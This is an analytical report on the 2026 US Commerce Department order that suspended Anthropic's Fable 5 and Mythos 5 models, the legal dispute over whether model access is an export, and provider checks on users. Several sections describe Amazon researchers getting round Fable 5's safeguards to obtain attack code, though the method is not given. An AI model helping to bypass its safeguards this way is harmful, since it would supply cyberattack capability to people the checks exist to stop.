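Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. It required a licence before the company exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. He relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order also covered civilians in countries such as Canada. Lawyers dispute whether giving someone access to a model is an export at all, and a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over it on 23 June.

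Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", but the legal term, "foreign person", is slightly narrower. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a foreign person under the EAR is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer could therefore lawfully keep using Fable 5 with a green card, but not with a work visa. To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality.

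### From launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

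Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm Eastern Time, according to someone at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and customers had lost access by about 10 pm.

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before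 Fable 5 came out.

The government had dealt with the Korean company much more simply. It asked Anthropic to cut off that one customer, and Anthropic did so without any threat of export controls, a source close to the company told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic could do this because it knew who its few Glasswing partners were, whereas it didn't know who Fable 5's users were.

### How serious was the bypass?

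David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that the bypass allowed "operability of a cyber weapon", that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

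Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen the model find as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. Anthropic later tested the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report and found that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had been shown the report by Anthropic, said the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask.

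The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this bypass, though most of it comes from the company or from someone it consulted. Neither Amazon's report nor the National Security Agency's assessment seems to be public. Officials also had a broader worry about Fable 5's safeguards, which were all that kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a general way round them eventually, and a minor bypass three days after launch was some reason to ask how long the other safeguards would hold.

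The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. The company evidently declined to withdraw the models that afternoon, since it withdrew them only after an order. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to deal with the problem, and the company had a fix in place before the end of the month.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It was serving Fable 5 to the public directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business customer in Ohio might have engineers from six countries using one account. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but applying for every foreign customer of a mass-market product would have been impractical.

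Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States, and users abroad can disguise where they are. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from putting a question to the model and forwarding the answer abroad. A foreign weapons institute with one willing American helper could therefore have kept getting answers from the model even if Anthropic had correctly verified every user's nationality.

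Lutnick named military-intelligence users in China and Russia as the danger, but they were already supposed to be shut out because Anthropic did not offer its models in those countries. Anyone there who used Fable 5 was presumably doing so under false pretences or through an intermediary. The order added a second prohibition to the one these users were already evading, but they lost access because of the general shutdown.

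Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended a full shutdown and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off. The sequence of events supports that reading, since officials had demanded a complete withdrawal before they sent the letter. One of them told Axios afterwards that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). If officials wanted a shutdown, the order worked, but it failed completely to separate foreigners from Americans, and Anthropic had no time to try a more selective restriction.

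### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained offline.

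This was the only stage at which the controls admitted some users and excluded others, and they did so by organisation. An Indian citizen working for a listed electricity company could use Mythos 5, but a British hospital's security team could not. In effect, the department relied on each listed employer to know its own staff.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. Accounts differ on how widely Mythos 5 returned, partly because legal permission and actual access differed. Lutnick said that nobody needed a licence for either model any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A 1 July update to Anthropic's announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), states that access to both models is restored. The body of the announcement specifies that Mythos 5 was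 back for "a set of US organizations" and that the company was still working with the government to extend it to other partners at home and abroad.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
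| From 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Mythos 5 had never been a public product, and it did not become one in July. Before the order, Anthropic had planned to give about 200 Glasswing partners access, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. The foreign partners were worse off than before the order, even though no licence rule blocked their access. Anthropic has since restricted a successor, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations.

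### What changed afterwards

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and says it succeeds in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so the lasting restriction depends only on what people ask.

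Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials early access to its most capable models, computing power for testing and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Officials and the company had no common scale for rating bypasses on 12 June. Anthropic later began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

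Anthropic probably did not change its privacy policy because of the order. Under the new policy, the company may ask some users for a government identity document and biometric data, and may collect information on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer presumed that Anthropic had added the citizenship wording to comply with the order, and the technology site Techzine guessed that the identity checks were meant to bring the models back. But PPC Land, a trade publication, dates the new policy to 8 June, four days before the letter, with effect from 8 July. Unless Anthropic added the citizenship wording later, it had decided on these changes before receiving the order to exclude foreigners.

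The policy would also have done little for compliance. The changes in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) apply only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform, where customers buy API access. A front company for a foreign weapons laboratory would more likely use one of those than a personal subscription.

### Was it wise to act so quickly?

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. A third party had just bypassed the safeguards on an Anthropic model with dangerous abilities, and hundreds of millions of people could use that model. Publishing a rule would have taken at least weeks, and by then an attacker could have carried out an attack. A shutdown could be reversed if it proved unnecessary, and Lutnick reversed this one after 18 days. A Commerce Department spokesman cited the speed of the settlement as a success in itself.

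The letter also gave officials leverage they had lacked. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release but expressly avoids any licensing requirement. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they decline the invitation. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request, and no export-control letter seems to have been needed.

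Critics reply that the order hurt defenders most. Mythos was helping them find and repair as many flaws as they could, while an attacker needs only one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. He and others fear that developers will now remove abilities that defenders use every day, to avoid a similar order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off security teams in partner countries. Several allied politicians took it as a warning about relying on American AI. Meanwhile, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the disputed demonstration from Kimi K2.7.

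Others object to how the department made its decision. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). The department had published no criteria and did not restrict comparable models. An official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. That may be true of the model's full abilities but not of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which made it harder to believe that their old quarrel had played no part in the decision.

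A short pause is easier to justify than a ban on foreigners. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks claimed, it was dangerous in American hands too, and the department should have suspended Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic fixed it. If the worry was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, officials did not need to bar Canadians or the foreign engineers at Anthropic whose help the company needed for the repair. The department appears to have chosen a foreigner ban because export law was the power it had available that Friday afternoon.

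## Is giving a foreigner access to a model an export?

Under the rules as BIS had explained them until June 2026, giving a foreigner access to a model is probably not an export. Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before someone sends an item abroad or reveals sensitive technology to a foreigner. The order to Anthropic was based on the assumption that a customer in Canada who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. But BIS had been telling cloud companies since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export. No court has ruled on the question. Anthropic obeyed the order, but a company that challenged a similar order would have a good case.

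### What counts as an export

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a centrifuge. An engineer can export it in a phone call. The definition lists "models" among its examples, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996.

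Most exports involve shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. The EAR also count releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. Its destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a firm in Texas shows controlled drawings to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, it has exported them to Canada.

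Technology is "released" when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. If a visitor walks past a machine and learns nothing about how it works, no technology has been released.

The June letter covered both ordinary and deemed exports. For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that an item left the country. For a deemed export to a foreign student in Boston, it would have to show that Anthropic revealed technology or source code to her. Its ability to show either depends on whether the item is the model's weights, the running model or the text that the model sends back.

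### The weights

The weights are the easiest case, because one person can send them to another as a file. Rozenshtein regards them as the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in the chip-access rule of November 2026, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). So in June 2026, before the rescission, Commerce had no list entry for weights that it was willing to enforce, though BIS can still require a licence for unlisted items by letter.

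A licence rule for weights would stop Anthropic from copying Fable 5 to a data centre in Singapore without permission. It could also apply to foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights, but this is arguable because the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. Weights are files of billions of numbers, so they look more like object code, though according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them probably is a release of technology.

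A rule that covered only weights would not stop a foreign weapons institute from using the model through an ordinary account, however.

### The running model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered similar services three times before companies began selling access to large language models. When a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet, BIS replied that this service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality.

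In the second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS confirmed that letting foreign nationals maintain a cloud company's servers is not a deemed export of the customers' files, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The company could still need a licence to give such an employee other controlled technology.

The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to the sale of AI access. It dealt with an online shop whose customers used complete applications on the seller's servers and never downloaded them. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign government agencies used encryption software that the seller would have needed a licence to send them. By that reasoning, Anthropic does not export Fable 5 when someone in Toronto uses it.

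Commerce could reply that each opinion addressed one company's facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that other facts might lead to other duties. The 2009 customer brought its own data and chose its own program, and the provider could not see what the customer was running. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the model, and officials were worried about the model's abilities. But the 2014 seller also supplied the software, and BIS still found no export of it.

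For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also has to deal with a 2016 BIS rule. In issuing it, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. As Harvard Law Review observes, someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, source code or internal design.

The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. Commerce could argue that access gives users the technology if they can copy a model's abilities from its answers.

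Distillation is a real problem, but a weak reason to call every conversation an export. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet cannot rebuild Fable 5 from the reply, and even a successful distiller gets different weights that imitate only some of the original's behaviour. Engineers can, with effort, work out source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. That comparison applies only to foreigners inside the country, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. At most, the risk of distillation could justify controls on customers who send suspiciously many requests.

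### The answers

Suppose a model gives a researcher in Tehran an unpublished method for producing a pathogen on the US control list. The list also covers technology for producing such pathogens, so a scientist in Boston who emailed the same method would need a licence. Because the researcher has received the text, the case doesn't depend on whether potential access counts as an export. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it said that using software in the cloud might involve an export of technology even though it involved no export of software.

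Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could defend its order on this ground. Some of what officials feared from Fable 5 might qualify, because the list also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. The list exempts information that people share to get a flaw fixed, so reporting a flaw to the company that has to repair it would not need a licence, but an answer containing working attack code for the same flaw could.

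Most answers, however, contain no controlled technology. Entries on the control list often cover only technology "required" for a listed item, which means the part specifically responsible for its controlled abilities. General advice on growing bacteria would not meet that test. The EAR also exclude published information, so a model that repeats a journal article exports nothing the rules cover. It is less clear whether that exclusion applies when a model combines twenty published fragments into a working method that nobody has published.

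The June letter did not use this theory. It required a licence for the two models without naming any type of answer, or any controlled item that an answer might help someone make. To defend a ban on all foreign access, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to justify it as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The case would depend largely on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass. Another difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review, is that answers the model has not yet written are only potential technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not enough.

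If Commerce did adopt the theory, it would also have to decide who the exporter is. In its 2009 opinion, BIS did not treat a cloud provider as the exporter of results that a customer produced on rented computers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that many AI developers want the same approach and argue that the duties should fall mainly on users. But an AI provider's own system composes the answer, which makes it hard to treat the provider as merely renting out computers. Commerce can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew what it was sending. A provider treated as the exporter could therefore break the law whenever its model gave a controlled answer to a foreigner, even one inside the United States. Its safest course would be to block such answers for everyone, which is roughly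 what Anthropic's classifiers already try to do.

### The legal grounds in the June letter

Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. Both apply to exports and transfers, so neither helps Commerce if access is not an export.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department may impose these controls as interim measures, without first publishing a full rule. An export-control expert told Reuters that it had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

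Under the Act, the government is supposed to identify such a technology first, through an interagency process with public comment. The four House members who questioned Lutnick in June also asked whether he had followed that process, according to Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). S&P Global reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed the order had not gone through interagency review. Kessler's view is that is-informed letters need no such review, but this is harder to defend when a letter relies on the emerging-technology power.

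The other ground was the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for any item at unacceptable risk of reaching the military-intelligence services of a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to bar every foreign person.

The best argument for such broad coverage is the risk of diversion, since a spy could use an account registered in Lisbon. BIS has good reason to worry about goods that pass through third countries, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to fears about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which this ground supported a licence requirement for every foreigner. Letters of this kind have usually concerned dealings with specific companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls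 Directive”* (2026).

Anthropic might have complied with the letter without closing any customer accounts. Lutnick told the company to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, according to the text reprinted by News Times. If answering a prompt is none of these, the letter did not restrict it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. But Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have recommended relying on that reading.

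Commerce had a more conventional option for controlling the models themselves. BIS can put a new technology in a temporary category of the control list, 0Y521, while it works out a permanent entry. It did this in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images automatically, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models above some published threshold. Other developers would then know whether the controls covered their models, but Commerce would still have to show that access is an export.

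Sanctions law covers services more clearly than export-control law does. The Treasury Department already bans Americans from providing some cloud-based services to Russia. But Treasury has nothing like an is-informed letter. Most sanctions also rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials". This exemption came up in the only lawsuit over the June order.

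### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the American customer that sued over the order, had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued in federal court in Washington that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company disputed that cloud access is a release of technology, asked the judge to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction.

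Legion also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which the emergency-powers law protects from sanctions. Congress added this protection in 1988 to stop presidents from using sanctions to block books, films and similar works, and later extended it to electronic media. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried informational materials.

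Those restrictions rested on the emergency-powers law, but Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. The closest equivalent in the EAR is the exemption for published technology and software. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, but it seems a poor fit because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

The constitutional right to free speech applies whatever statute the government cites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compares the order to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, when courts accepted that computer code can be protected speech. The people in those cases wanted to publish their own code. A court would have to decide whether the same protection covers a customer's access to a model that its developer keeps secret.

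Legion would also have faced a procedural obstacle, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that it gave poor reasons.

The judge never ruled on any of this because Legion dropped its claims soon after Lutnick withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion might have persuaded the court to continue the case, since Commerce had kept the option of restoring the controls, but it had regained access to the model and had little reason to pay for more litigation. No other case on the question appears to have reached judgment by December 2026.

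### The Remote Access Security Act

The House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill that would largely settle this question, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the wording is broad enough to cover AI models too.

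The US House's *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can license and punish. The bill defines this as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. Commerce would first have to determine that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The weights on Anthropic's servers are under US export jurisdiction, so a foreign person using the model from another location would be accessing them remotely. The definition does not mention the border, so it would cover a French student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia, just as it would cover one in Paris.

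Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today, since Congress would not otherwise need to grant it. Judges are wary of such inferences because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has. Still, the bill shows that the House shared the industry's understanding of the existing rules five months before the June letter.

The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists as still before the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three other technology bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act but not the Remote Access Security Act, to the annual defence act. Unless the Senate passes the bill before the new Congress meets in early January,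 supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

The bill would give Commerce the power it assumed in June, but providers would still have to find out which users are foreign.

### Rules aimed at weapons work

The EAR already contain rules much closer to a ban on weapons-relevant use. Sections 744.2, 744.3 and 744.4 require a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will be used for nuclear explosives, certain missiles and drones, or chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable. Exporters must resolve warning signs before going ahead, and those who avoid learning the truth cannot use ignorance as a defence.

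These end-use controls would apply if Anthropic sent weights to a company it knew was working on a missile. They would probably also cover a technical answer given to a known bioweapons laboratory, even if the answer concerned nothing on the control list. But they are still rules about exporting items, so the doubts about access to a running model apply to them too.

Section 744.6 avoids those doubts because it restricts what "US persons" do, whether or not there is an export. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned the cloud company that it would need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries, even though the service was outside the EAR. The rule has since broadened. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "support" now includes any contract or service that may assist or benefit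 the forbidden work. The rule applies whether the underlying technology is American, foreign or freely available.

Section 744.6 applies to US persons, a term that covers American AI companies, their foreign branches and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese doctoral student in Ohio is therefore a US person if she helps a weapons programme, even though she is a foreign person when her employer shows her controlled technology. The section does not apply to a foreign weapons scientist working in his own country, but it does apply to the American company that answers his questions.

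The weak point is the requirement that the provider know about the weapons use. A provider has that knowledge if a weapons institute emails it asking for help with a missile guidance system, but not if an anonymous account asks routine questions about bacterial growth. A company that monitors its users may also acquire knowledge that a less careful competitor lacks, for example when its classifiers repeatedly flag the same customer. The rule against deliberate ignorance limits the advantage of not looking, but a company can still choose not to build an expensive monitoring system without being deliberately ignorant.

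BIS can supply the knowledge itself by informing a US person, under section 744.6, that a particular activity could involve support for a weapons programme and needs a licence. BIS could tell a provider to stop serving a named laboratory and anyone the provider knows is acting for that laboratory. This would have suited the danger Lutnick described much better than his letter did, because section 744.6 also covers support for military intelligence in the same countries as section 744.22. He could have restricted the service without claiming that a chat session is an export. But officials would have had to identify suspect users, and the order would have done nothing about the ones they didn't know.

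On 13 May 2025, BIS applied these rules to AI in a policy statement on training models for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. US persons who support such training, and suppliers of advanced chips for it, may need a licence if they know that the customer will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement does not directly cover a customer who only asks questions of a finished model. It might cover a provider that lets such a customer use its own data to train a customised version, a service that many providers sell.

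For ordinary weapons, the closest rule is in the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require permission before a US person gives a foreigner a "defense service". This includes help with designing or producing weapons on the US Munitions List. An American engineer who uses a model to improve a foreign army's artillery shells without permission breaks this rule. It is an open question whether the model's provider also breaks it when the army asks the model directly, because perhaps nobody at the company intended to help or even saw the request.

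In December 2022, Congress expanded Commerce's powers to include controls on US persons who support any foreign military, security or intelligence service. The earlier law mentioned only military intelligence. BIS proposed rules under this power in July 2024 but does not appear to have completed them. The proposed rules could cover much of the conventional weapons work that the existing end-use controls miss.

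### European and British law

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 defines an electronic export more broadly than the EAR do. It covers sending software or technology outside the Union and "making available" either one in electronic form to people outside it. A German company that puts controlled drawings on a server where a customer in Dubai can open them has probably exported them, even if the customer never opens them. This makes the American argument that potential access alone is not an export harder to use in Europe.

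The Regulation still covers software and technology, not the service of running them. If a customer can use a model but cannot download it, the provider has arguably made neither available to him. The EU's control list also does not appear to have an entry for model weights. An EU government that copied the June order would therefore face much the same objection as Commerce.

EU law has no general deemed-export rule, so a French company can usually show controlled technology to a foreign employee in Lyon without an export licence. The rule on technical assistance is a partial equivalent. The Regulation defines this assistance to include advice, instruction and the passing on of working knowledge "by electronic means". The rule covers help given to people abroad and to residents of other countries who are temporarily in the Union. A provider needs permission if its national authority has told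 it that the items involved are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the provider already knows of such an intended use, it must tell the authority and wait for a decision.

An AI model's answers fit the word "advice" in the EU Regulation at least as well as they fit "technology" in the EAR. The Regulation is also narrower than section 744.6 in that the assistance must relate to an item on the EU's control list. It would cover advice on using a listed fermenter to produce a weapon, but not advice on using an unlisted kitchen appliance. Each member state enforces the Regulation separately, so a German notice to a German provider does not bind a French one, although governments share information about their decisions.

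Britain kept the EU's older definition of an export after Brexit, so making technology available electronically to someone abroad counts as an export there too. Its Export Control Order 2008 also bars anyone in Britain from giving technical assistance to someone abroad without a licence if they know, or the government has told them, that it is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. The rule covers help with anything, whether or not it is on a control list. The British government could therefore order a provider to stop helping a particular foreign laboratory without first deciding whether access to the model is an export.

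## Can a provider tell who its user is?

A government can order a provider to stop helping a particular weapons laboratory, but the provider can obey only if it recognises the laboratory among its customers. Checking customers can tell the provider a good deal, though it reduces their privacy and loses the provider some business. Even then, the provider rarely sees direct proof that someone is working on a weapon for a foreign state, so it usually has to rely on indirect evidence.

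A hypothetical customer is a Brazilian engineer who lives in Dubai and works for a small firm there whose main client is another country's missile programme. She uses her real name and doesn't try to hide anything.

### The steps of an end-user check

Location is the easiest thing to check. The provider sees the internet address a customer connects from and can compare it with her phone number and billing address. These signals would place the engineer in Dubai, but they wouldn't show that she is Brazilian. They can also be wrong, because internet traffic often passes through other countries. Checking location intrudes little on privacy, but a provider that blocks whole countries will also lock out a Canadian customer visiting one of them on business.

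A card payment adds the country of the issuing bank and usually a name. The bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity, so the provider benefits from that check without seeing any documents. But the payer may not be the user, since the engineer's firm may pay for its whole team with one card. Free accounts have no payment data, and a provider that required a card from everyone would lose many free users.

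Identity documents tie an account to a person much more firmly. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card from most countries, and may also ask for a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for example to decide an appeal.

Even this check may not establish nationality, because many countries issue driving licences to foreign residents. A passport would not always have been enough for the June order either, since it doesn't show whether the holder has a green card. The engineer's passport would show that she is Brazilian but not who employs her.

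Many customers dislike handing over a passport to use a chatbot. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that identity checks would frustrate some users and drive others away, and that Anthropic would have to defend its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals process.

If the customer is a company, the provider can check its registration and owners. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number. In high-risk cases, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that exporters also collect the names of owners, directors and subsidiaries, with the size of each shareholding, and compare them with government lists of restricted parties. The paper is mainly about chip exporters, but a model provider could ask the same questions.

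Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks "medium", meaning that they give real assurance but a sophisticated adversary can get past them. The rating is their judgement, not a test result. The engineer's firm might pass without deception, because company registers record owners and directors but not clients. The checks are hardest on new and very small companies, which have few records to show, and on firms in countries where ownership is confidential.

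The provider can then ask what the customer wants the service for. A declaration does not prove anything, but a false one gives the provider a clear reason to close the account and may help a prosecutor show that the customer deceived the company. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* makes giving false or misleading information a material breach of contract. Even an honest declaration can be uninformative, since the engineer could truthfully write "flight simulation". The question is also intrusive for other customers, such as a drug company that may have to describe unpublished research to an outside firm.

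Next, someone can compare the declaration with the customer's known activities. If a small accountancy firm says it needs help with virology, the provider should ask why. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using business registers, annual reports and financial statements, and would give the job to accredited auditors who know the country, though no such accreditation system exists yet. They rate this step "low" because an adversary with moderate resources can set up a company whose stated business fits the request. The step also penalises honest customers who are moving into a new field.

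After accepting a customer, the provider can monitor what she does. Classifiers flag or block individual requests, and staff can search stored conversations for patterns over weeks. Only this step examines actual use, and it might pick up the engineer's questions about missile guidance regardless of her passport or employer. But many questions about flight control would look the same if she were designing a crop-spraying drone.

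Monitoring is also the most intrusive step, because the provider has to keep customers' conversations and sometimes have people read them. Honest users lose some service too. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that it considered probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

### When the customer is an intermediary

Most of these checks examine the provider's direct customer, who may not be the person using the model. Anthropic could have checked Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, without learning anything about the lawyers who used Legion's software. In the Azure case that Microsoft took to court, the stolen API keys belonged to legitimate paying customers, so better checks on those customers would not have identified the thieves.

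When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the platform may be the company that opens the account and takes the payment, so the model's provider may lack that information. Anthropic requires extra steps to recover it under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which loosens the cyber safeguards for approved security professionals. Customers on cloud platforms must link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. On one of Google's services, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet let people review automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has exempted from its data-retention rule.

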